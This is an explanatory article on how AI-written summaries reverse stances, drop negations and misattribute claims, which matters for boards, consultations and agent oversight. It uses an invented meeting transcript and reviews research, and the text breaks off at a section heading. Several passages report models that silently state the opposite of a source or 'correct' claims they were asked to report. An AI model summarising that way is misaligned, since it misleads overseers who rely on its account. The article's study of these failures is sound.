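# Stance reversal and misattribution in AI summaries used for oversight

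## Why overseers read summaries, and what makes a summary faithful

Stance reversal occurs when a summary reports that a speaker or document supports a proposal they actually oppose, or vice versa. Misattribution means crediting a statement, decision or position to the wrong person. Human minute-takers have always made both mistakes, and so do the large language models that now write many of the summaries people use to supervise institutions and other AI systems.

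An overseer here is anyone who must judge, approve or correct something based on a record. The full record, called the source, may be a transcript, a submission, a policy text or a log of actions. An overseer who reads only the summary cannot see where it departs from the source.

Officials who run public consultations rely on summaries because of the volume of responses. In 2025 the Scottish Government asked the public how it should regulate cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and received more than 2,000 responses. An AI tool called Consult identified the main themes and sorted the responses under them. Officials also read every response this time, but according to the UK government's *Government-built "Humphrey" AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, they would soon stop doing so for major consultations and would check the themes and the sorting on a dashboard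 instead. By the UK government's count, Consult has since supported 38 live consultations in ten departments. DSIT's *Consult*, the technology department's public record of the tool, describes its output as a first overview of the themes and says analysts still have to do the deeper work.

Company boards have less to read, but also less time. Lang, Lien and Timmermans (2026), in *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom*, surveyed board members in Norway. Of the roughly 500 who described how they use AI in board work, 40% used it to pre-read or summarise board papers, 39% to take notes and 32% to draft minutes. The respondents volunteered and were unusually keen on AI, so these figures are an upper bound. *How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026), written for the consultancy Deloitte, reports more hesitation. Nearly half of public companies had not formally enabled AI for board activities,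 and most respondents did not know whether their directors used such tools. Some elected bodies have refused to use AI. Councillors in Perth, Australia, turned down a staff request to record committee meetings with Microsoft's Copilot, and PerthNow's *City of Perth Knocks Back Staff Plea to Use AI* (2026) lists inaccurate attribution among their reasons.

The third group of overseers reviews the work of AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out long tasks. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes one run in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning research paper. The agent and its 79 sub-agents generated about 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than a reviewer could read closely. Pilditch and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, therefore have language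 models label the phases of such a run, and they link every label to the passage it describes. They added the links because they feared that model-written analysis would otherwise be "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims".

Reading the full log instead does not work well either. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched small groups of people check an agent's work. Step-by-step logs detailed enough to expose errors overwhelmed them, while accounts of the overall process could hide mistakes in individual steps. Sometimes an AI agent, rather than a person, reads the summary. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, describes how an agent that has run for a long time replaces most of its history with a handoff summary, which its next instance uses to continue the work.

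### How a language model writes a summary

Some older summarising programs worked by extraction. They scored the sentences of a document and copied out the highest-scoring ones, so every sentence in the summary came from the source. Language models usually produce abstractive summaries, which are made of new sentences. Given the source, the model computes a probability for every possible first token of the summary. It selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats this for the next token until the summary is complete. Nothing in this procedure requires a sentence in the summary to match any sentence in the source.

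The classic way to train such a system is to show it documents paired with summaries written by people, and to adjust it until it gives those summaries a high probability. For a document D and a reference summary made up of the words w₁, w₂, … wₙ, training raises the sum

log p(w₁ | D) + log p(w₂ | w₁, D) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁, D).

Each word contributes one term to the training loss, so the penalty for giving "not" too low a probability is exactly the same as for an equally improbable "the", although the first mistake can reverse the sentence's meaning and the second is harmless. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, made the general point that word-level training does not necessarily reward a model for keeping to its source. Developers have since added more training stages, many of them based on which of two answers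 people prefer, and these create other incentives.

The same paper includes an example of an unfaithful summary. A news article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for mayor of London, and named Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. One system's summary described Khan as a former mayor who had been picked to stand again. The sentence was fluent and on topic, and nearly all its material came from the article. More than 70% of the one-sentence summaries in the study contained some unsupported content. The systems were small and dated from 2020, so the figure is weak evidence about current models, but researchers still use the terms the paper introduced.

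Compression makes faithfulness harder because a summariser has to drop some words, and the ones that carry the topic ("release", "audit", "March") look like the ones to keep. Words such as "not", "unless" and "she said" don't carry the topic, but they change how the rest of the sentence should be read. Deleting "not" from "The panel will not approve the release" keeps six of the seven words and leaves a grammatical sentence, but it reverses the panel's position. "Unless" ties a decision to a condition, which is lost if a summariser keeps only the main clause. "She said" attributes a claim to a person, and without it the claim reads as fact.

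Quality scores based on shared words barely reflect such changes. Maynez and colleagues found that ROUGE, the standard word-overlap score, tracked faithfulness less well than tests of whether the summary follows from the document. This explains why a model can drop a small word with little effect on its score, but it does not show how often current models do so.

### Support, contradiction and omission

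A summary is faithful if the source supports every claim in it, meaning that anyone who accepts the source as an accurate record would have to accept each claim too. Linguists call this relation entailment. It allows paraphrase and inference. For example, if a transcript shows three of five members voting yes, a summary may say that a majority voted yes. But a transcript records what people said, so if a finance director says in it that the budget is sound, it supports the claim that the director said this, not the claim that the budget is sound.

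A claim can fail this test by contradicting the source, meaning that the two cannot both be right. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives a simple example in which the source reports that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the summary says the regulator rejected it. A claim can also fail because the source neither supports nor contradicts it. The same survey describes a hypothetical summary that adds that China has started trials of a Covid-19 vaccine, which the article neither mentions nor rules out. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) calls such claims neutral. The technical literature calls contradictions "intrinsic hallucinations" and unsupported additions "extrinsic hallucinations".

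Stance reversal is a contradiction on any definition, but misattribution is harder to classify. Suppose the head of legal objects to a plan, and the summary attributes the objection to the head of security. Incomplete notes might not rule out that security objected too, so the claim could count as neutral under the surveys' definition. Maynez and colleagues instead call an error intrinsic when the summary misrepresents material from the document, which includes assigning a real objection to the wrong person. Their definition seems better for oversight because it treats the error as a distortion of the record, whether or not the notes rule out the claim.

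Every summary leaves things out, so omission alone doesn't make a summary unfaithful. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026), a study of meeting assistants, scores faithfulness and completeness separately, where completeness is how much of the relevant information in the transcript an answer covers. A summary that never mentions the one dissenting member can therefore be faithful and still mislead. But leaving words out of a claim that the summary does include can make that claim unfaithful. For example, shortening "approve if the tests pass" to "approve" is unfaithful because the original doesn't support unconditional approval.

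The definition is also strict, because one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. If each sentence scores 1 when the source supports it and 0 when it does not, the summary's score is the lowest sentence score. A three-sentence summary with one error therefore scores 0, although its average is 0.67. People who rate summaries often seem to use something closer to the average, though the evidence for this comes partly from LLM judges.

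An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or check another model's output. For example, it might be given a document and one sentence of a summary and asked whether the document supports the sentence. Judges also make mistakes. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) used five judges, which disagreed with a human annotator on about 10% to 29% of sentences, depending on the judge and the material.

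Zhang and colleagues ran those five judges over four collections of summaries that people had already rated. Of the summaries the raters had passed as faithful, between 2% and 40%, depending on the collection, had at least one sentence flagged by all five judges. When an annotator checked a sample of these against the documents, 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unfaithful. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to be wary of any figure based on a single overall rating per summary. The strict rule is the natural one for an overseer, whose decision may depend on the wrong sentence. Its weakness is that it counts a slightly wrong date the same as a reversed vote, so the rate of unfaithful summaries alone doesn't show how serious the errors were.

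### Faithful is not the same as true

A faithful summary represents its source accurately, even when the source is wrong. If a manager tells a board that a fault has been repaired when it has not, a faithful summary reports that the manager said so. The board will need that record if it later investigates the fault. If the summarizer corrected the claim without saying so, the summary would be closer to the truth but would no longer show what the manager had told the board.

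Researchers have disagreed about whether a summary may add information that its source lacks. Maynez and colleagues argued that it may add background knowledge if the additions are correct. One of their systems correctly supplied the year of the London election, which the article did not give. That could well improve the summary for a newspaper reader. The case is weaker for an overseer, who has to know what the record contains and cannot tell which details were added. Maynez and colleagues' own results also weaken the case, since over 90% of the additions from outside the documents were wrong.

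Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested whether models report claims that conflict with what they learned in training. They wrote 940 pairs of documents in the style of institutional reports. The documents in each pair were identical except that one stated a claim the models accept and the other stated its opposite. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. When simply asked for a summary, every model was less faithful to the document whose claim conflicted with its training, by 4 to 32 percentage points. Some summaries weakened the claim, for example by changing "confirmed" to "claims". The worst stated the opposite of the document without indicating any change.

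That last behaviour is pure stance reversal, but the test produced it with material such as health misinformation. The gap nearly disappeared on political and moral questions, where the models did not strongly favour one answer. An argument over a release date is probably more like those questions than like misinformation, so this mechanism may explain few of the errors in ordinary minutes and more of those in summaries of submissions that contain false or offensive claims.

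### An example: eight lines and a summary

The following transcript is invented. Five people at a company are discussing whether to release a system on 1 March.

| Line | Speaker | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ortiz (chair) | We have to settle whether the system goes out on 1 March. |
| 2 | Bell (operations) | I support releasing on 1 March. |
| 3 | Chen (security) | I won't approve the release unless the outside auditors sign off first. |
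| 4 | Dahl (legal) | Haddad in the privacy team told me she thinks the logging is inadequate. I haven't looked at it myself. |
| 5 | Evans (testing) | The failure rate might be around 2 per cent, but we have only run the short tests. |
| 6 | Dahl (legal) | I wouldn't call a limited trial unreasonable. |
| 7 | Bell (operations) | After what Dahl passed on, I withdraw my support for 1 March. |
| 8 | Ortiz (chair) | Then we decide nothing today, and we meet again after the audit. |

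Chen's refusal in line 3 comes with a condition. In line 4 Dahl relays the opinion of Haddad, who is not in the room. Evans hedges the estimate in line 5, line 6 contains a double negative, and in line 7 Bell takes back the position from line 2. None of this is unusual for a meeting. Now suppose that a director who did not attend receives this summary:

> The group discussed releasing the system on 1 March. Bell supported the date, and Chen will approve the release once the outside auditors sign off. Dahl said that the logging is inadequate and called a limited trial unreasonable. The failure rate is around 2 per cent. The group will meet again after the audit.

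The summary reads well. Everyone named in it was at the meeting, every topic in it came up, and the first and last sentences are accurate. The three sentences in between contain several errors, which later sections analyse line by line.

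## Negation: how language models handle "not", "unless" and "withdrawn"

In the invented meeting, Dahl says "I wouldn't call a limited trial unreasonable", and the summary reports that Dahl called a limited trial unreasonable. The summary keeps the speaker, the topic and the adjective, and drops only the contracted "not".

Linguists describe such errors by separating a negation into its cue, the word or part of a word that negates, and its scope, the part of the sentence the cue applies to. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) gives the example "I do not call customer service often", where the cue is "not" and the scope is "call customer service often".

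A summary can keep a negation word such as "not" and still get its scope, the part of the sentence it negates, wrong. "The committee did not approve the plan because of its cost" has two readings. If the scope is only "approve the plan", the committee rejected the plan because of its cost. If the scope also includes "because of its cost", the committee may have approved the plan for some other reason. A summary that says "the committee did not approve the plan" gives only the first reading, and an overseer who sees only the summary won't know that the original was ambiguous.

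Official records also negate in many ways besides "not":

| Form | Example | What the cue applies to | What remains if the cue is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | The board did not approve the budget. | approve the budget | The board approved the budget. |
| Prefix | The safety data are incomplete. | complete | The safety data are complete. |
| "without" | The team released the update without a security review. | a security review | The team released the update with a security review. |
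| "failed to" | The contractor failed to report the leak. | report the leak | The contractor reported the leak. |
| Double negative | A delay is not unlikely. | "un-" applies to "likely", and "not" to "unlikely" | A delay is unlikely. |
| Exception clause | Staff may open the files except where a court has sealed them. | opening the sealed files | Staff may open the files. |
| Cancelling verb | The regulator withdrew its approval. | the approval, from that day on | The regulator gave its approval. |

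This section includes exception clauses such as "unless" and cancelling verbs such as "withdrawn", although some linguists would not count them as negation. When a summary omits one, the effect on an overseer is the same as when it omits "not": they believe that a permission or an approval holds when it doesn't.

### The double negative, "unless" and "withdraw" in the transcript

Dahl's sentence in line 6 has two negation cues. The prefix "un-" applies to "reasonable", and "n't" applies to "call a limited trial unreasonable". The summary kept "un-" and lost "n't", so it attributes to Dahl a judgement Dahl declined to make. Dropping both cues would be a smaller error. The summary would then read "Dahl called a limited trial reasonable", but someone who won't call a trial unreasonable may think it reasonable or may have no firm view. The safest summary keeps both cues, even though it saves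 hardly any words.

Chen's "unless" in line 3 makes the auditors' sign-off a necessary condition for approval. Chen said there would be no approval without it. According to the summary, Chen will approve once the auditors sign off, which makes the sign-off a sufficient condition. Chen did not promise that, though people often hear a promise in sentences like Chen's. Chen could refuse after a clean audit, say because of a new security flaw, without contradicting anything in the transcript.

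Verbs such as "withdraw", "revoke" and "rescind" cancel something stated earlier, possibly many pages back. Bell supports 1 March in line 2 and withdraws that support in line 7. The summary's "Bell supported the date" matches line 2 but omits the withdrawal, so reading line 2 more carefully would not have prevented the error. "Bell opposed the date" would also be wrong, since a person can stop supporting a proposal without opposing it. A similar error in an AI agent's handoff summary could make a withdrawn approval look valid to the instance that continues the work.

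### Finding the cue and the scope

Yanaka and Yamamoto tested whether two small language models could identify negation cues and their scopes in sentences from online reviews. They gave each model ten worked examples and no instructions, then a new sentence. The newer model, Qwen3-4B, found the cue in 64% of sentences, about the same as a simple baseline that used shallow heuristics. With the cue marked, it copied out the correct scope 76% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 33% when it had to give only the last word of the scope, and it got no sentence entirely right when it had to label each token as inside or outside the scope.

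All the formats ask for the same information, so a model that knew where the scope ended would be expected to get similar results with each. But the models also had to guess the task from the examples, and some of the failures probably came from misunderstanding it. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the only negation words in the sentences were "not", "no" and "n't". The results show that scope is harder to recover than it looks, but they are weak evidence about the models that now write official summaries.

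### Questions that contain "not"

Researchers have tested larger models mostly by asking them questions. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 105,048 question pairs built from six existing collections, which cover facts, logic puzzles and pictures. Each pair contains a question such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and the same question with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" inserted. Any answer other than Madrid is right for the negated version, so a model that can answer the original question has the information it needs to answer the negated one.

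The study covered eight models and included only the cases where a model had answered the original question correctly. Gemma 3-27B did best, giving the same answer to the negated question in 37% of those cases, and Llama 3.1-8B did worst, at 71%. The two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, gave the same answer in 52% and 40% of cases. When models did change their answer, the new answer was nearly always in the right category, such as another city rather than a person.

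These rates are high for such an easy task, but the questions are strange. Yoon and colleagues used a language model to filter out faulty questions, and told it not to reject any merely for being unusual. A person asked "What is by no means the capital of India?" might well assume the wording was a mistake and answer New Delhi, and a model trained to be helpful may be doing something similar. Other results in the study are harder to explain that way. Models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident of it. Each model also tended to favour a particular answer to negated questions, and it failed especially often when that was the answer it had to avoid.

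*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) compares negation by "not" with negation by prefix, using questions about words such as "probably" and "must". One prompt states that Savir must be at a party and asks whether it is incorrect that Savir will probably be there. The correct answer is no. Replacing "incorrect" with "not correct" doesn't change the literal meaning, but it cut accuracy across 29 models from 52.3% to 33.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 79% to 18% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 78% to 21%.

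Guessing would give about 50%, so a score of 18% means the model was consistently reading the question in a different way. Hasan and colleagues say the likely reason is that "Is it not correct that…?" can also invite agreement. Many people would answer yes too, and Sonnet's share of "yes" answers rose from 24% to 85% when the wording changed. The researchers also switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so the scores reflect immediate answers. The drop is therefore weak evidence that models miss the word "not".

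Negated questions pose a different risk for anyone who summarises hearings. When a committee member asks a witness "Is it not the case that you approved this?", the summariser has to decide whether the member is asking or accusing, and cannot tell from the word "not" alone.

### What happens inside the model

Two research groups have studied how "not" changes a language model's internal computation. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates in each layer. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons then transform each list separately. The model uses the list at the last position to determine the next token. Researchers can run a model on a sentence with and without "not", replace some of the numbers in one run with the matching numbers from the other, and see whether the answer changes.

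*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly available models on 648 pairs of unfinished sentences, each pairing an affirmative sentence with a negated one such as "An animal that cannot fly is a". It compared the probabilities the models gave to a right and a wrong ending. The models favoured the right ending for 92% to 97% of the affirmative sentences but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, where chance would give 50%. They still registered the negation, since adding it shifted the balance towards the right ending in at least 95% of the pairs, though often not far enough to make that ending the more probable one.

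Zhou and colleagues considered two ways a model might handle "not gas". It could bring up states of matter in general and then push down words related to gas, which they call suppression. Or it could build a representation of "not gas" that points to "solid" and "liquid", which they call construction. They examined Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in detail and found signs of both. In the middle layers of the Llama model, attention heads promoted words that fit the negated phrase, such as "solid", in more than 80% of the examples, and pushed down words related to the original concept in more than 30%. The researchers concluded that construction is the main mechanism.

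The failures came from later layers, where attention heads promoted words that often occur together, so "fly" made "bird" more likely whether or not the sentence contained a negation. Zhou and colleagues blocked these heads by letting them read only the first token and the current one. Accuracy on negated sentences rose to between 64% and 69%, and accuracy on affirmative sentences barely fell. Each figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best layer at which to start blocking by testing every layer on the same sentences. About a third of the negated sentences still came out wrong, so word association can't be the whole explanation.

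Yoon and colleagues traced a similar process but located the weakness elsewhere. In Gemma 3-12B, information about "not" reached the end of the question mostly through words such as "the capital of". It then made the heads that had been retrieving the answer attend less to "Spain", made other heads strengthen the general idea of a city, and made certain neurons promote a particular candidate, such as "Paris". These neurons tended to promote the same candidates whatever the original answer was, which explains why a model can fail when the promoted candidate is the one answer it should avoid.

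The same changes occurred in the failed cases, but they were weaker. One head's attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, and from 38% to 17% when it repeated itself. Doubling the effect of the negation on the selected neurons changed about 41% of the failed answers.

The two accounts differ on what causes the errors. Zhou and colleagues attribute them to a shortcut that overrides a sound mechanism, while Yoon and colleagues find that the mechanism itself is often too weak or picks the wrong alternative. Both could be right, since the groups used different models and different sentences. "Not gas" has obvious opposites, unlike "not Madrid", which may be why construction looked so prominent with one set of sentences and a stock answer with the other.

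### A training method that strengthens the correction

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method. A model gives every possible next token a score before turning the scores into probabilities. The method takes the scores for the original question and for the negated one, and sets a target:

target = original + β × (negated − original), with β at least 1.

If β is 1, the target is the model's existing output. A larger β exaggerates the effect of "not" on that output. For each question, the researchers chose the smallest β at which some other token beats the original answer by a set margin, using a larger margin when the model had been more confident. They then trained the model to match these targets while penalising any change in its answers to ordinary questions.

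After Gemma 3-12B was trained on questions from one of the six collections, the share of its answers that changed under negation rose from 58% to 97% on new questions from that collection and from 47% to 85% on the other five. Its average on four general tests hardly changed, going from 78.0% to 77.7%.

Standard training methods also got the model to change its answers, but after ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, it relied on a handful of stock replies. Training on preferred and rejected answers changed every answer on the familiar collection, but more than half of the new answers were of the wrong kind. The new method avoided both problems. It helped much less when the answer to avoid was also the model's most likely answer, raising the share of changed answers only from 34% to 40%.

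Whether any of this would make summaries more faithful is unknown, because the researchers trained and tested the model on questions.

### From questions to summaries

To answer a question such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", a model has to reject a word it strongly associates with the question and come up with an answer that the question does not contain. A summariser that reads "The panel will not approve the release" could simply copy the sentence, including the "not". It would get the decision wrong only if it dropped the "not" while rewording, attached it to the wrong phrase, or missed a later sentence that cancels an earlier one. The question benchmarks test none of these steps, so the 37% to 71% does not measure the share of negated decisions that a summary reports backwards.

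The effect of confidence may carry over, though. If a text denies something that a model's training makes very likely, the summary could assert it anyway, as happens with Madrid. That would fit Zahraei and colleagues' findings on summaries of documents that contradict a model's training. Training creates no such expectation about whether Chen approves a release on 1 March, so a reversal there would need a different cause, such as an error in compression.

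The tests also omit many of the forms in the table above. Yoon and colleagues used four ways of saying "not", and Zhou and colleagues left words such as "unhappy", "seldom" and "nobody" for future work. Hasan and colleagues covered prefixes and one kind of double negative. None of these groups tested "except where", "unless" or "withdrew", which in regulations and minutes often determine what someone is allowed to do.

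### Counts of negation errors in summaries

Only a few studies have counted negation errors in summaries directly, and the more recent ones come from medicine.

The early figures come from *CONFIT* (Tang, Nair and colleagues, 2021), which sorted the errors in summaries of conversations into eight types, including missing or mistaken negation. People checked how three systems of the time (BART, Pegasus and T5) summarized 100 short chats, and found a negation error in 4%, 7% and 1% of the summaries, respectively. For 20 long meetings, the figures were 20%, 5% and 25%. With so few meetings, 25% is only five summaries, and the differences between systems could easily be chance. The gap between chats and meetings is more believable, because meetings averaged 289 turns and chats averaged 11.

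Tang and colleagues defined most of their error types by comparing a system's summary with one written by a person rather than with the conversation, so mistakes and omissions in the human summary carried over into the error counts. They also trained the systems to tell good summaries from deliberately damaged ones. This reduced negation errors in chat summaries to 1% for BART and 2% for Pegasus, although none of the damage they describe involved adding or removing a "not". In meeting summaries the effect was inconsistent, and Pegasus made more negation errors than before. All of these systems are long obsolete, so the figures are a poor guide to present risk.

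In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors compare 450 GPT-4 notes with the consultations they described. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 contained something the consultation did not support, and 56 of these negated a relevant fact. That is about 0.4% of sentences, but an overseer reads whole notes, and the negations could affect up to one note in eight if each was in a different note. Most were in the treatment plan, where they contradicted what the doctor and patient had said. The researchers considered them the most worrying type of error, since a reader who hasn't heard the consultation cannot tell which version is true.

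Results varied widely around this average. Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments with different instructions and procedures. One of them, in which the model first broke the consultation into separate facts, produced 54 of the 191 faulty sentences in 25 notes, while one of the best produced three. A carefully designed system would therefore probably do better than 0.4%, and a careless one worse. The category covers notes that deny a fact, so a note that dropped a "not" might have been counted under another heading. Another reason for caution is that the researchers worked for Tortus, a company that sells this kind of software.

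The most recent evidence comes from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three note-takers on sale in 2026 and collected 565 notes. A language model proposed 13,678 possible errors and set aside those it rated unimportant. The same model and one from another developer then tried to refute each of the remaining 5,898, with a third model to break ties. The 618 findings that survived include 16 in which a note recorded that a patient had no swelling or redness, contradicting the consultation. In one case the patient reported inflamed knees, the examination confirmed it, and the note listed both symptoms as denied. All 16 come from four consultations, and the method can count one error more than once. The study shows that false denials occur in current products but gives no reliable rate for them.

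Fox and colleagues also found an error much like the one about Bell. A clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately withdrew the suggestion and chose a wrist brace instead. Notes from two of the three products recorded the thumb splint as fitted. This is one consultation, so it can't show how common such errors are. But when the researchers tried to classify the error under the published schemes for note-taking errors, they found no category for a retracted treatment. Earlier studies that used those schemes would therefore not have counted such errors separately.

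## Reported speech: whose claim is it?

A summary can keep every "not" in its source and still get wrong who is making the claim. In "Tom says Legal does not object", the writer vouches only for Tom having said it, and Tom vouches for what he says about Legal. The reader knows Legal's own view only through Tom. Linguists call it reported speech when a text quotes or paraphrases what someone said. Each party's commitment is how far that party presents a claim as true.

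A writer who reports "Tom says Legal does not object" claims only that Tom said so, and the sentence is accurate even if Tom misunderstood Legal. Shortening it to "Legal does not object" makes the writer vouch for Legal's position. "Tom does not object" attributes that position to Tom. "Tom says Legal approves" keeps both names but overstates what Tom said, since a department that has not objected to a plan may not have read it. Any of these versions could mislead an overseer who needs Legal's agreement before signing.

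### One event, a label for each source

FactBank, a collection of annotated news text that Saurí and Pustejovsky published in 2009, records such differences by labelling each event separately for each source. Murzaku and Rambow (2025), in *Zero-Shot Belief*, explain the method with the sentence "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers", which contains two events, the saying and the phasing out. The author presents the saying as a fact, so it is labelled "true" for the author. The phasing out is "true" for the company but "unknown" for the author, who has only passed on what the company said. "Unknown" means that the text doesn't commit the author either way, not that the author has doubts. The other labels are "false" and "probable". Most later collections, including the widely used CommitmentBank, record only the author's or speaker's own commitment.

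Line 4 of the invented meeting has one more layer. Dahl relays Haddad's view that the logging is inadequate and adds "I haven't looked at it myself". Labels in the FactBank style would look like this:

| Claim | The transcript | Dahl | Haddad, according to Dahl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl relayed an opinion of Haddad's | true | true | no label |
| Haddad gave Dahl that opinion | unknown | true | true |
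| The logging is inadequate | unknown | unknown | true |

The summary says "Dahl said that the logging is inadequate". That changes Dahl's label in the last row from "unknown" to "true" and removes Haddad, although Dahl had taken care not to endorse the opinion. These changes matter because, in the transcript, Bell withdraws support for 1 March "after what Dahl passed on", which was a second-hand report that nobody at the meeting claimed to have checked. A director who reads only the summary would have no reason to ring Haddad.

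### What the reporting verb adds

The choice of verb also affects who vouches for what. Take the sentence "The contractor … that the valve was faulty":

| Verb | Was the valve faulty, for the contractor? | And for the writer? |
|---|---|---|
| said | true | unknown |
| admitted | true | usually true, and awkward for the contractor |
| denied | false | unknown |
| claimed | true | unknown, often with a hint of doubt |

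If a summariser replaces "said" with "admitted", the writer seems to accept that the valve was faulty, and the contractor seems to have had something to hide. "Claimed" doesn't change the labels, but it casts doubt on the contractor. Some summaries in Zahraei and colleagues' study made a similar change, turning "confirmed" into "claims". "Denied" works like a negation cue, so a summary that drops the verb but keeps the rest reverses the contractor's position.

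These are tendencies, and readers often ignore them. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) describes a 2019 study of 137 verbs by Ross and Pavlick, in which both people and BERT, an early language model, tended to take whatever followed the verb as true. Keeping "she said" in a summary therefore lets readers treat a claim with caution, but many may not.

### Can models keep the sources apart?

Murzaku and Rambow gave seven language models sentences from FactBank, with written instructions but no worked examples. Each model had to list the events, find every source and label each event for each source. An answer counted only if the source, event and label were all correct. They scored the models from 0 to 100 using F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that were correct with the share of the correct answers it found.

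OpenAI's o1 had the best score for the author's own commitments, at 78.9. DeepSeek's R1 had the best score for nested sources, meaning people or organisations whose words the author relays, at 25.3. For both models, a separate program picked out the events beforehand. This help raised author scores by 5.9 points on average and nested scores by only 2.0. R1 still scored 72.0 over all the labels together, so a model can get a respectable overall score while mostly failing on relayed claims.

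R1's mistakes on nested sources give some idea of why. It got the source wrong in 123 cases, often by naming the author instead of the person quoted, or by failing to work out who "it" referred to. It missed 77 events and added 73 that FactBank does not include. It chose the wrong label in 53 cases, typically by marking an event as true or probable when the source had not committed to it, such as the purchase in "Mary offered to buy an apple". Nearly half of these errors are about what qualifies as an event, which depends partly on FactBank's conventions and matters little to an overseer. The author scores depend on the same conventions, though, so the conventions probably don't explain most of the gap. The models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

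*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models still had this difficulty a generation later. It gave models 895 short stories and asked them to list the facts of each story and what every character believed, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. Models recovered the narrated facts more reliably than the beliefs of particular people. The best F1 for the whole list was 61.6, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. This score isn't comparable with the 25.3, because the texts were different and an LLM judge matched answers by meaning. It also depends on the choice of judge, since scores rose by 14 to 19 points with a more lenient one.

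Models had more trouble deciding which characters shared a piece of information than handling extra layers of nested belief. When Bawatneh and colleagues supplied the beliefs and asked models only to label them, accuracy was 72% for a character's beliefs about the world and 75% for beliefs about someone else's beliefs. But some models answered every ordinary question about a story correctly while recording that a character knew of an event that happened in that character's absence. So if an overseer asks a summarising tool one question about who knew what, a right answer is only weak evidence that the tool has kept everyone's knowledge separate.

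### False beliefs and hearsay

A model may lose track of who holds a belief because it starts checking whether the belief is true. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten openly available models statements of the form "I believe that X", followed by "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes, whatever X is. With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower when X was false than when it was true. With "vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "seriously doubt", accuracy was about 14 points higher when X was false, as one would expect if models were judging whether the doubt was justified.

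The models' written reasoning points to the same cause. On false claims, answers that included an explicit fact-check were right 25% of the time, and the rest 76%. When Nguyen and Salim then told the models not to fact-check, accuracy on false claims rose from 48% to 81%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Telling them to fact-check lowered it to 37%. The models were therefore able to do the task, but were mostly judging whether the claim was true instead.

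The questions are odd, and the study did not include the leading commercial models. But the failure it describes would be serious in a summariser, which has to report what people said even when it is false. Nguyen and Salim themselves warn that note-taking assistants may correct statements that people wanted them to track or quote.

At least models usually give second-hand claims less weight. Jhang showed them a short scene and asked how probable a conclusion was, for example that it had rained. Separately, the models answered again with an extra sentence that made the conclusion more or less likely. That sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". With the first wording, the estimates moved 16 to 29 points in the right direction. With the second, they moved 2 to 9 points less in 13 of 15 model set-ups, including recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol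 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Giving less weight to a claim from an anonymous "someone" seems sensible, though Jhang had no human answers to show how much less. In at least seven of the set-ups, the hearsay version also made estimates move in the wrong direction more often, which is harder to defend as caution. These results cover how models read an attributed claim, but not whether they keep the attribution when they write a summary.

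### From news reports to conversations

Some of the earlier work on summarising reported speech used news. Gangi Reddy, Elfardy and colleagues (2022), in *SUMREN*, found that reported statements made up 45% of the content of 633 news articles, and complained that the usual summarisation datasets largely ignored such statements. They built a dataset of 745 examples for summarising what one named person said about an event.

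Their system extracted the statements, grouped them by speaker, and then wrote the summary. A major step was recognising that "Biden", "Joe Biden" and "he" referred to the same man. With that step, the system identified the speaker of a statement exactly in 70% of cases, compared with 19% without it. Human raters scored GPT-3's summaries from 1 to 3 for consistency with the statements. The average was 2.76 when GPT-3 worked from the whole articles and 2.92 when it worked from the extracted statements.

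One of their examples shows a limit of this approach. Jamie Yuccas, a television correspondent, was reporting on preparations for a solar eclipse in Oregon. She relayed a local mayor's joke that people might have to do without their newspaper or their Starbucks, then said in her own words that there would be minor inconveniences but the plan was pretty good. When GPT-3 summarized whole articles, it attributed to her a prediction that this would be the most observed eclipse in history, which she had not said. When it worked from the extracted statements, it dropped that claim. But although the statements were all grouped under the right speaker, it attributed her opinion to the mayor, reporting that the mayor had told her about the inconveniences and the good plan.

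### Viewpoint distortion in DIAL-SUMMER

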